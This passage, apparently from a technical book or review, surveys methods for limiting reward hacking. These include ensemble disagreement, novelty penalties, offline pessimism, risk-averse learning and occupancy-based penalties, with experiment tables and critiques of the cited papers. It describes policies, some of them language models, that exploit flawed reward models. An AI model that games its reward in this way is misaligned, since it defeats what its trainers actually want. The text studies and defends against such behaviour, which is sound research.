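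Giving the evaluator a few known answers worked better. When Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer into its prompt for 10 per cent of the problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1 per cent, accuracy declined slightly but did not collapse. The known answers gave the evaluator information it could not get from its own judgement or from another model's. The experiment covers problems with definite answers, and many kinds of harm have no equivalent of an answer key.

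### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Models can agree about a response that is unlike anything in their training data, so some researchers measure unfamiliarity directly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied this to best-of-N selection with a single reward model. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample ordinary responses from the language model on a set of training prompts.
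2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for these responses.
3. For a new response, measure how far the prediction is from the actual features. The error should be small for familiar responses and large for unusual ones.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the reward, and choose the response with the highest result.

The method needs no extra labels. Yu and colleagues tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, on the harder maths problems of MATH-500, and on BBH-Hard, a set of difficult tasks outside mathematics. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K. Each entry in the table gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

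| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

When responses were selected by the reward model alone, adding more candidates eventually made results worse, which is reward hacking by selection. The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two unfamiliar sets, the team would have done better to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar response. On BBH-Hard, the reward model was so misleading that including it halved accuracy at N = 512. No single penalty strength suits every task, because the right one depends on how bad the reward model is, which the team may not know.

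In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer to a question about laundry first out of 1,000. The answer also ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choosing responses in the expected format, which is useful in a maths test but is little evidence that the penalty reduces harm.

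Unexpectedly, a larger predictor matched the features more closely but gave worse selections, because it also predicted the features of unusual responses well. Predicting the features of a random network instead of the reward model's gave a final accuracy of at most 74.9 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 81.0.

A novelty penalty can catch an error that every reward model shares if the response is unusual. If the language model often flatters its users and the reward model scores flattery highly, flattering answers are familiar and the penalty doesn't affect them. It also penalises an unusually good answer as much as an unusually bad one. A penalty for leaving a reference policy has similar limitations. The novelty penalty depends on ordinary responses being acceptable.

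### Disagreement built into the test

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* reports a larger effect than any of these studies. The method combines disagreement among five estimates of an action's value with disagreement among three annotators about its reward. It then divides the average value by a factor that grows with both:

$$J=\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(a\,\sigma_m+b\,\sigma_h)}.$$

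Here $\sigma_m$ is the spread among the value estimates, $\sigma_h$ is the spread among the annotators, and λ, $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the discount. The five estimates predict future reward, so they aren't reward models, but the method uses their disagreement in the same way.

In the main test, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. The grid also contains traps that each add 4 points to the observed reward but reduce the true reward. On the largest grid, the method cut visits to traps by 93.6 per cent compared with an ordinary learning algorithm. Another comparison in the same paper, on a grid of the same size, reports far fewer visits for both methods but a similar reduction of 92.9 per cent.

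The annotators were programs, and their behaviour largely explains the result. One gave steady scores close to the true reward. The second consistently gave the traps a fairly attractive reward, and the third gave them erratic rewards, so disagreement was high at the traps by design. The paper explicitly assumes that the expected error in the reward is limited by a function that rises with uncertainty. The experiment shows that discounting works when this assumption holds, but not whether real annotators disagree about the things that real reward functions get wrong.

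On the smallest grid, the researchers tested the method with parts removed. The ordinary agent made 16.2 trap visits. An agent that measured both kinds of disagreement but didn't use them to discount the value made 13.5. Discounting by annotator disagreement alone reduced the visits to 9, discounting by disagreement among the value estimates alone reduced them to 4, and using both reduced them to close to zero. The drop to 4 is the more encouraging result because it didn't rely on the programmed annotators to signal the traps, though it comes from a very simple environment.

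Dividing by uncertainty also raises the score of an uncertain action when its value is negative, which subtraction doesn't do. The paper's proof that more uncertainty lowers the score applies only to positive values. If an agent must choose between a well-understood action worth −5 and an uncertain one worth −10 with a divisor of 4, the first keeps its score of −5, the second scores −2.5, and the agent picks the worse action because it is uncertain. A team that uses this formula can avoid the problem by ensuring that values can't go below zero, or by subtracting the penalty instead.

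### Testing whether the spread marks the errors

Before training against a spread penalty, a team can check whether its reward models disagree more about the responses they misjudge than about those they judge correctly. They may not. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 finding by Gleave and Irving that the estimated uncertainty of language reward models was only weakly related to their error. Eisenstein and colleagues repeat Gleave and Irving's suggestion that shared pretraining may have caused this, so the result could differ between ensembles.

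The test needs pairs of responses for which the team knows which is better:

1. Collect pairs with a verdict that doesn't come from the reward models, such as an exact check of the answer or a careful review by experts. Include responses that have already been through selection or training, such as the winners of a large best-of-N search, because these are where the reward models' errors will have concentrated.
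2. For each pair, take every model's score for the first response minus its score for the second. Working with differences removes the arbitrary constants. The average difference gives the ensemble's verdict, and the standard deviation gives the spread.
3. Separate the pairs that the ensemble gets wrong from those it gets right. Work out how often a randomly chosen wrong pair has a larger spread than a randomly chosen right one. If the answer is about half the time, the spread carries no useful information about errors.
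4. Repeat step 3 for each type of error, such as false claims, flattery, excessive length and dangerous advice.

The last step matters because a good overall result can hide the errors that training will exploit. Suppose an ensemble gets 40 pairs wrong. In 30 of them, the worse response makes a false claim, and the average spread is 1.8. In the other 10, the worse response flatters the user, and the average spread is 0.3. The average across all 40 is about 1.4, well above the 0.6 for pairs the ensemble gets right. The penalty would still make flattery more attractive, because it lowers the scores of most alternatives by more.

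The spread also has to be large enough to change the choice. In the example with β = 1, response B has a mean of 6 and loses to A only if its standard deviation is above 1.5. A standard deviation of 1 would be double A's and would stand out clearly in the test, but B would still win. The team should therefore also apply the penalty to the test pairs and count how many choices it corrects and how many it spoils, since some of the responses the models disagree on will be good.

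The outside judge's verdicts also need checking. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the judge is another language model, its random errors look exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Errors the judge shares with the ensemble are worse, because they hide the ensemble's error. In their study, the two outside judges, from different model families, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Afrin and Shihab recommend using two checks that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge, but few open-ended tasks have an exact verifier. Without one, the team will probably have to pay people to review a few hundred responses closely.

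If the spread is no larger on some type of harmful response, a bigger penalty won't help with it. But the team can add some of the reviewed examples to the reward models' training data, which corrects the score directly. It should set the rest aside to repeat the test on the new models.

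## Keeping a policy inside safe training data

Retraining reward models on reviewed examples works only for harms that somebody has already found. Designers can also limit what the policy does by training it on recorded behaviour and keeping it close to that behaviour. If the recorded behaviour is acceptable, even a badly wrong reward may then do little damage.

### Why offline algorithms score unseen actions low

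In *offline reinforcement learning*, an algorithm has to find a good policy using only a fixed data set, without trying out actions itself. Each step in the data set consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

The algorithm estimates the value of actions missing from the data by generalising from recorded ones, and some of these estimates come out too high by chance. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick overestimated ones. Suppose the delivery robot's logs contain no trip down a certain flight of steps, and the algorithm estimates that route's return at 16. The robot will prefer the steps to the bridge. An online agent would fall down the steps once and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't try the route.

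Modern offline algorithms therefore use pessimism. Some penalize actions more the rarer they are in the data, some rule out rare actions, and others keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) studied what pessimism does when the reward is wrong.

### A grid with a key and some lava

The simplest example is a grid of 25 squares in which an agent has 20 steps to reach a key. The true reward is +1 for the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other action. The data contain 500 episodes. In 100 of them the agent takes the best route to the key and stays there until time runs out. In the other 400 it walks into the lava, and the recording stops.

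Behaviour cloning, which copies the most common action in each state, also walks into the lava and scores −1.19. Li and colleagues compared it with PEVI, a pessimistic algorithm that works backwards from the last step. PEVI subtracts $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ from the value of an action recorded $n$ times, and it gives a very low floor value to any state with no further action in the data. It scored 0.92, the best possible, and scored the same when Li and colleagues replaced every reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or its negative.

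Under the negated reward, for example, the agent gains 1 point for lava and loses 1 point for the key. Suppose the floor value is −30. The recordings stop at the lava, so the lava route is worth roughly 1 − 30 = −29. The recordings of the key route continue to the last step, so the floor value doesn't apply and that route is worth −0.92. The agent therefore goes to the key, even though the reward penalises it.

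The agent could do this only because someone who knew that lava was bad had stopped the recordings at the lava.

### What the theorem requires

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm finds a policy that does fairly well under every reward function that matches the labels on the recorded steps, whatever values it gives elsewhere. One of these functions imposes a huge penalty for each step outside the data, so a policy can do well under it only by staying inside. The algorithm therefore acts as if it were maximising the labelled reward while constrained to stay within the data support for the whole run. Li and colleagues call this tendency the survival instinct.

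Keeping a policy inside its training data resembles worst-case planning over candidate rewards, except that the candidates disagree only outside the data. If the reward gives the wrong penalty to a harm that appears in the data, pessimism doesn't correct it.

The constraint helps only if the policies that satisfy it are good. *Positive data bias* measures this using a class of possible reward labels, right or wrong. For each label, it considers the policies that come close to maximising that label while staying within the data. If the worst of all these policies falls short of the best possible policy by at most ε under the true reward, the data have a positive bias of 1/ε, so a shortfall of zero means an infinite bias.

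Data collected entirely by an optimal policy have infinite bias, because the only way to stay inside them is to copy that policy. Data from poor policies can also be biased if people stop bad runs early, as in the grid, so that longer runs are better. But a data set can show good behaviour on average and still lack positive bias. If an expert driver brakes for pedestrians 999 times and speeds up once, the data include an example of speeding up, and a wrong reward can make it attractive, although plain imitation would rarely repeat it.

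Two corollaries apply to offline algorithms that are pessimistic enough. First, the algorithm can learn a nearly optimal policy if the data cover what the best policy does and either the reward is correct or the data have a positive bias. Second, if the data cover only safe states and some policy can stay within them, the learned policy will visit only safe states with high probability, whatever the reward. The theory does not account for the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within those states, which can be considerable.

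### Training on zero, random and negated rewards

To test the theory, Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, CQL and IQL are popular with practitioners, and the decision transformer predicts actions from recorded runs without explicitly maximising return. The main tests covered 15 data sets from D4RL, a standard collection for simulated walking and running robots, and 15 tasks from Meta-World, in which a robot arm handles objects.

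The table gives ATAC's scores on six D4RL data sets, where 100 is roughly expert performance. "Medium" data come from a middling policy, "medium-replay" data from many policies, and "medium-expert" data from a middling policy and an expert.

| Data set | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
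| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Halfcheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

The hopper is a one-legged robot that earns reward for staying upright and moving forward. The negated reward penalises both, yet with the medium data, the agent trained on the negated reward did better than the one trained on the true reward. It stayed upright for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, while the runs in the data averaged 457. Those runs end when the hopper falls, so the longer ones show better performance.

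On Meta-World's peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82 per cent of the time with the true reward and between 83 and 92 per cent with the wrong rewards, compared with 58 per cent for behaviour cloning. On the drawer-opening task, ATAC's success rate fell from 72 per cent with the true reward to 35 per cent with zero rewards, and behaviour cloning beat both with 88 per cent.

The researchers had to prepare the data to get these results. For the wrong-reward tests on the hopper and walker2d, they removed the steps in which the robot fell, because otherwise falling would have counted as staying inside the data. In Meta-World they marked successful runs as finished, which the algorithms treat as staying at the goal forever. They say that without these marks, the data would generally have no positive bias. The agents' good behaviour therefore depended partly on information about success and failure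 that people had put into the data by means other than the reward.

The scores are also somewhat higher than someone without the true reward should expect, because Li and colleagues used the true score to choose the strength of the pessimism separately for each data set and each set of labels. For the hopper's medium data, the setting they picked for ATAC differed by a factor of 100 between one wrong reward and another.

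### Where the data gave little protection

The halfcheetah is a running robot whose episodes always last 1,000 steps, however badly it runs, so staying inside the data doesn't favour good runs over bad ones. With the medium-expert data, whose runs score from about 0 to nearly 100, agents trained on any of the three wrong rewards did worse than behaviour cloning. The expert data protected the agent because they contained few bad runs to copy.

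The hopper's score depended more on having the correct reward when it trained on the varied medium-replay data than when it trained on the narrower medium data. With the true reward, it scored 101.5 on the varied data and 84.8 on the narrower data. With the negated reward, it scored 48.1 on the varied data and 91.5 on the narrower data. A team that doubts its reward may therefore be safer with a narrower dataset, although researchers' usual advice to collect data that are as varied as possible is good for a team that trusts its reward.

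CQL failed badly on four of the five walker2d data sets. On the medium data it scored 81.4 with the true reward but 2.0 with zero rewards, 1.2 with random ones and 14.5 with negated ones. A control experiment suggests that the wrong rewards weren't the main cause. When the researchers kept the true reward and only removed the falls from the data, CQL scored 2.1, while ATAC scored 86.4. Li and colleagues suspect that CQL's value estimates become unstable without the records of how episodes end. A team that cleans its data this way should check that its algorithm still works with the reward it trusts most.

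They tested the safety corollary on 16 data sets from SafetyGymnasium, which records a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every step with a cost, then trained ATAC and PSPI as usual. ATAC kept the total cost within the allowed limit on nine data sets, while the best specialised safety algorithm for each data set did so on seven.

ATAC did much worse on the four circle tasks, where its costs were between 2.8 and 6.0 times the limit. The specialised algorithms also did poorly, but on one circle task the best of them kept its cost to 0.69 times the limit, compared with 2.79 for ATAC. ATAC might have failed because deleting the unsafe steps makes every remaining state safe but doesn't ensure that any policy can stay among those states, which the corollary also requires.

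### Using wrong rewards as a test

Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a way to find out how much the data contribute. If $J^\star$ is the best achievable true return, and the other three terms are the true returns of policies trained on zero, random and negated rewards, their estimate is

$$\text{estimated bias}=\frac{J^\star}{\max\{J^\star-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{rand}},J_{\text{neg}}),\,0\}}.$$

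If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three policies gets 80, the estimate is 100 / (100 − 80) = 5. If the worst gets 20, it is 100 / (100 − 20) = 1.25. With 100 as the best score in the table, the estimate is about 12 for the hopper's medium data and 1.7 for the halfcheetah's medium-expert data.

The estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the data. For walker2d's medium data, it is 3.7 with ATAC and 1.01 with CQL. It also depends on where the return scale starts. Adding 100 points to every return in the first example changes the estimate from 5 to 200 / 20 = 10 without changing the policies. Reporting the worst return alongside the ratio is safer.

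A team can run the test on its own system:

1. Copy the data set three times and relabel the copies with zero, random and negated rewards. If the data identify some kind of harm, make a fourth copy that pays for it, such as 40 points for every collision.
2. Fix the pessimism setting beforehand, then train policies on every copy and on the original proxy. Use several random seeds. One of the hopper agents trained with PSPI averaged 101.1 over two seeds during tuning but 58.8 over ten new ones.
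3. Run all the policies in a simulator and measure both task performance and harm. Some of these policies may be dangerous, so they should not control real equipment.
4. Run a behaviour-cloning policy for comparison.

If even a policy rewarded for collisions rarely collides, the data give it little opportunity to do so, and an error in the collision penalty matters much less. If harm rises sharply under one set of reward labels, safety depends on the reward. If every policy, including one trained by behaviour cloning, does about the same amount of harm, the harm probably comes from the data.

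A team that can label collisions should also correct the penalty for them in the proxy. The fourth copy is more useful as a test for harms that nobody has labelled, just as Lavaland left out a known hazard to imitate an unknown one. The three standard relabellings don't cover every possible error, so a good result on them is encouraging but doesn't establish that the actual proxy is harmless.

### Getting similar caution from a risk measure

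Rigter and colleagues apply one risk measure to the pooled predictions of several environment models, which stand in for a posterior over what the environment might be. Their method, called 1R2R, therefore needs no separate penalty for unfamiliar actions. It generates imaginary experience one step at a time:

1. Start from a recorded state and let the current policy choose an action.
2. Draw a number of possible next states from the pooled models.
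3. Estimate the value of each one and reweight them towards the low values, as the imagined adversary did with the bridge runs.
4. Pick the next state from the reweighted set and add the step to the training data.

An ordinary algorithm then trains the policy on a mixture of real and imaginary steps. Outside the data the models disagree, so the worst of the possible next states are very bad and the action gets a low value. For Gaussian models whose value estimate changes at a constant rate $K$ as the next state changes, the CVaR of that next state's value at α = 0.1 is about

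$$V-1.75\,|K|\sqrt{\sigma_E^2+\sigma_A^2},$$

where $V$ is the value at the average prediction, and $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_A$ again stand for model disagreement and chance.

In several tests by Rigter and colleagues, risk aversion served the same purpose as offline pessimism. When they removed the risk measure, the average score on the hopper's medium-replay data fell from about 93 to 55, and training broke down completely on some other data sets. On a few, removing it made little difference.

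The two kinds of caution lead to different choices when a familiar action has variable results, because 1R2R penalizes that action as much as an unfamiliar one. In an example with a single choice of action, an ordinary learner picked 1, which was well outside the data. Within the data, 0.4 had the best average result, but the risk-averse learner picked −0.35 because its results varied less.

If the delivery robot's logs cover both routes well, an algorithm that is pessimistic only about sparse data will still send it over the bridge, which has the better average. 1R2R would probably send it through the courtyard, as CVaR over the logged runs did.

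In a currency-trading test, the extra caution lowered the average result but improved the worst runs. The agent had to convert 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline, at a random exchange rate. 1R2R averaged 78.8 overall and 64.0 in its worst tenth of runs. Without the risk measure, the same method averaged 99.7 overall and 31.4 in its worst tenth.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) presents a related method, RAMBO, alongside 1R2R. RAMBO trains the environment model itself to make pessimistic predictions outside the data. This guards against errors in the model without penalizing risk that comes from chance. In the currency test, RAMBO averaged 99.6 overall and scored 28.7 in its worst tenth. Someone who wants only the protection of staying inside the data should choose a method like RAMBO or apply the risk measure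 only across models, as Benyamine and colleagues do.

1R2R also differs from PEVI because of the factor $K$, and this difference matters more when the reward is wrong. If every reward is zero, every state has the same value, so $K$ is zero and the penalty disappears. PEVI still avoids unrecorded states in that case, because its floor value is below the worst possible return. 1R2R penalizes an unfamiliar action only if the models predict outcomes that differ in proxy value. If their predictions differ on whether the robot will hit someone, and the proxy deducts 2 points for that, the penalty is small. Li and colleagues prove guarantees for several pessimistic algorithms, but not for 1R2R.

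### Data that contain the harm

Pessimism does not protect against a harm that occurs often in the data, such as the courtyard collisions. Deleting the harmful steps can make the problem worse if outcomes depend on chance. In the simulated hopper, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so deleting a fall leaves no record of the action that caused it. In the courtyard, the same action leads to a collision on three trips in ten. If the team deletes those trips, the route always returns 12 points in the remaining logs. That is more than the bridge's 11.8, so even a risk-neutral robot now takes the courtyard.

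Stopping the recording at the collision, as in the grid with lava, works better. Three in ten of the logged trips still end there, and a pessimistic algorithm gives that ending the floor value. With a floor of −100, the courtyard is worth about 0.7 × 12 − 0.3 × 100 = −21.6, so the robot takes the bridge. This amounts to a large penalty for collisions, which the team can apply only if it can recognise them.

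Gaps in the data can also cause harm. If only reckless drivers worked in a district, the data contain no safe driving there for a policy to copy. Li and colleagues warn that data can be biased against what the designers want, in which case even the correct reward won't produce the right behaviour. They add that a policy may pick up racial or gender bias from its data, and that relabelling the rewards may not remove it.

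### Policies that go on learning

The protection also weakens when a policy starts to learn from its own experience. A robot trained on safe logs may later explore, cross the courtyard and record the trip. After enough such trips, the data covers the courtyard well, so pessimism no longer discourages the robot from crossing it and its behaviour there depends on the reward.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution in the offline stage can make later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on pairs of better and worse responses, using direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. They trained one version at each of three values of β, a coefficient that sets how strongly training discourages departures from the original model. They then trained each version online on GSM8K maths problems, with the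 average score of three small reward models as the proxy and the share of correct answers as the true measure.

Their measure of damage is the amount by which the proxy reward exceeds the accuracy, each divided by its starting value, summed over the online training. The damage was 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1.00 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that conservative training narrows the range of the model's responses and pushes them away from the reward models' training data, into regions where the scores are unreliable. This explanation doesn't fit their other measurements. The average distance from the training data fell from about 0.175 to 0.163 as β rose. They acknowledge this in their results and suggest that low diversity causes the reward models to disagree, but their conclusion still describes responses moving away from the data. The entropy of the model's output,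 a measure of how varied it is, was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three settings. Their derivation shows that entropy rises with β, although they present it as proof that entropy falls.

Disagreement between the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09. Most of the rise was between the two lower settings, but most of the damage occurred between the two higher ones.

The damage figures are also doubtful. The difference between the ratios was negative for most of the training, and the measure ignores negative values. For the least conservative model, the difference fell as low as −3 million. A number that size would result if the measured accuracy started at zero, because the formula would then divide later accuracy by about 0.0000001. In that case, the negative values would reflect answers getting better, and the low damage score might be due more to the formula than to the training.

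The online stage also differed between the models, because the strength of its own penalty for moving away from the starting policy depended on β. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of offline and online caution. The paper reports no error bars or repeated runs. It calls the increasing order statistically significant, but three results in random order would come out increasing one time in six. Its recommended limit of β = 1.08 comes from fitting a curve with three adjustable parameters to three points, and Sahoo and colleagues accept that the perfect fit is weak evidence for the curve.

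In these runs, the proxy and the accuracy sometimes diverged even though the starting policy was cautious, which is a reason to measure harm again after online training. The runs are not good evidence for making offline training less conservative. To keep the protection while collecting new experience, a team could have people check the new runs before adding them to the data, and then retrain offline.

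## Staying near a reference policy when the proxy is only correlated with the true reward

When a policy keeps learning, its designers can't rely on a fixed data set to constrain it. They can still penalise departures from a reference policy that behaves acceptably, such as the hand-written controller that the delivery robot has used for a year. They may be unable to list candidate rewards or say where the proxy is wrong. But if they know that the proxy and the true reward are correlated on the steps the controller takes, they can get a guarantee about the true return, as long as the new policy stays close to the controller's behaviour.

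### Measuring how far a policy has moved

A policy's *occupancy measure* is the share of its steps in which it takes each action in each state. Papers usually give later steps less weight, but the robot's trips are short enough that we can ignore this. To simplify the arithmetic, we divide the robot's steps only into those on the pavement and those in the courtyard. The controller takes 99 per cent of its steps on the pavement and 1 per cent in the courtyard.

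The *chi-squared divergence* compares a new policy's occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$ with the reference policy's, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(L-1)^2\big]=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}-1,\qquad L=\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

A policy that spends 10 per cent of its steps in the courtyard has χ² = 0.9²/0.99 + 0.1²/0.01 − 1 = 0.82. If it spends half its steps there, χ² is 24.3. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which RLHF normally uses, rises only from 0.14 to 1.61. Both divergences are infinite if the new policy takes a step that the reference policy never takes.

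RLHF also measures distance differently. It compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in a given state, and ignores how often they reach that state. One changed turn at a junction barely affects the robot's action probabilities over a whole trip, but it can put the robot in the courtyard for eight minutes. Laidlaw and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation of diabetes care, where a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step left patients' typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They also prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee anything about the true return. The two ways of measuring distance are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, but they differ once a model holds longer conversations or uses tools.

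### What a correlation guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *r-correlated* if its reward has a correlation of r, greater than zero, with the true reward across steps sampled from the reference policy. The two rewards may differ by any amount on steps that the reference policy rarely takes. The definition excludes proxies that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, because their correlation isn't positive. Hacking, as before, means earning a lower true return than the reference policy.

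To state the guarantee, rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the reference policy's steps. Let m be the new policy's average proxy reward on this scale. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that its gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(m-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

This suggests maximising the proxy return minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The multiple is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation, so a better proxy needs a lighter penalty. The method is called occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). In a large environment χ² is too hard to compute directly, so ORPO trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's steps from the reference policy's. ORPO then estimates L from the discriminator's output and lowers the reward for each step in proportion to that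 estimate.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), a different group from the one that studied risk-conditioned fine-tuning, optimize for the worst case in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy, and look for the policy with the highest worst-case return. This is max-min planning over candidate rewards, but unlike in the methods that sampled candidates from a posterior, nobody has to list the candidates, and the reference policy serves as the zero point. The imagined adversary can change how steps are scored but not how often they happen, which is the reverse of the adversary in CVaR.

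Their lower bound on the gain is

$$r\,m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}.$$

A short derivation shows where it comes from. Write the rescaled true reward for a step as

$$T=rP+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,E,$$

where P is the rescaled proxy and E is the part of the true reward that the proxy misses. Over the reference policy's steps, E has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation with P. Under the new policy, P averages m and E averages some unknown e. Because P and E are uncorrelated, an extension of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives m² + e² ≤ χ². So e can't be lower than $-\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}$, and substituting this value gives the bound.

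Raising the proxy by m therefore uses at least m² of the χ² distance, and in the worst case all the rest goes into lowering E. The table shows the results for a correlation of 0.6 and a proxy gain of 1.

| χ² | Gain guaranteed by the max-min bound | Gain guaranteed by the ORPO bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1.5625 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.20 | −0.22 |

At χ² = 1, the policy has moved only as far as needed to raise the proxy, and the true gain is at least 0.6. Beyond χ² = 1.5625, neither bound guarantees a gain, and at χ² = 2 the true reward could fall by 0.2. The max-min bound is tighter, but both bounds reach zero at χ² = m²/(1 − r²), so they guarantee a gain for the same policies.

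A policy is certified only if $m/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is greater than $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is 0.8 here. Using a doubtful policy less often reduces the possible loss but doesn't help the policy pass. If the robot follows the new policy on one trip in ten and the old controller on the rest, the possible loss, $m$ and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ all shrink by a factor of ten, so the ratio $m/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ stays the same.

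The guarantee assumes that the team knows r and that the new policy only takes steps that the reference policy sometimes takes. The second assumption resembles the data-support condition in offline learning. If it fails, the correlation doesn't limit how bad a new step can be.

### Results in five simulated environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in the traffic, epidemic and diabetes simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, and in two other environments. In their diabetes simulation, the proxy is the cost of treatment and the true reward is the patient's health, so the hacking policy gives too little insulin instead of too much. One of the other environments is a chatbot, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. In the other, a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler from which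 every tomato looks watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training seeds, where higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
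| Proxy, χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the reference. The usual KL penalty prevented this but brought almost no improvement in the epidemic and diabetes simulations. The occupancy penalty improved on the reference policy in all five environments, and in the diabetes simulation it did nearly as well as training on the true reward. For the chatbot, where occupancy and action penalties are the same, the advantage of χ² over KL was small compared with the variation between seeds.

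These results are for the best penalty strength in each environment, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A team without the true reward would have to rely on its estimate of r and would probably do worse.

Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies in the same environments and compared them with ORPO. They chose r for their own method by the worst-case return, which doesn't require the true reward. The worst-case rows below are in standard deviations, and the reference policy scores exactly 0 on them.

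| Measure and method | Traffic | Epidemic | Diabetes | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79,700 | 15.97 | 5.96 |
| True reward, ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49,700 | 16.51 | 9.10 |
| True reward, max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48,200 | 16.32 | 8.24 |
| Worst case, ORPO | −19,600 | −5,310,000 | −27.5 | −1.84 | −1.51 |
| Worst case, max-min | −268 | −63 | −1.7 | −0.10 | −1.37 |

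Max-min training made the worst case far less bad in four of the five environments, and its true reward was higher than the reference policy's in all five. ORPO had a higher true reward than max-min training in three. But every worst-case score is negative, so the bound didn't certify any of these gains. Training also fell well short of its objective, because an algorithm that maximised the worst case could copy the reference policy and so would never score below 0.

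Liu and colleagues traced part of the problem to ORPO's discriminator, which ORPO updated too rarely and which therefore underestimated L on steps that the reference policy seldom took. When they trained the discriminator for longer, the share of steps in the traffic simulation that the reference never took fell from 0.038 to 0.018 per cent. With max-min training it was zero. In the epidemic and diabetes simulations the discriminator found no such steps under any policy, but it may simply have failed to detect them. The published worst-case scores leave out runs that contain such steps, so they are somewhat too favourable.

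The results depended heavily on r. Liu and colleagues published results for nine values of r in every environment except the chatbot. In 23 of those 36 settings, the max-min policy had a lower true reward than the reference policy. ORPO also fell below the reference policy in 21 of the 36 when they matched its penalty to the same values of r, although those penalties covered only a narrow range. A small r didn't make training safe. In the diabetes simulation, every r from 0.1 to 0.6 produced a worse policy than the reference, and every r from 0.7 to 0.9 produced a better one.

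Choosing r by the worst-case return can also introduce bias, because that return depends on r. One traffic policy had a worst-case return of −2,795 at r = 0.1, −268 at r = 0.3 and −22 at r = 0.9. If a team scores each policy at the r used to train it, the team will tend to prefer policies trained with optimistic assumptions about the correlation. The team can avoid this by scoring all the policies at the same r.

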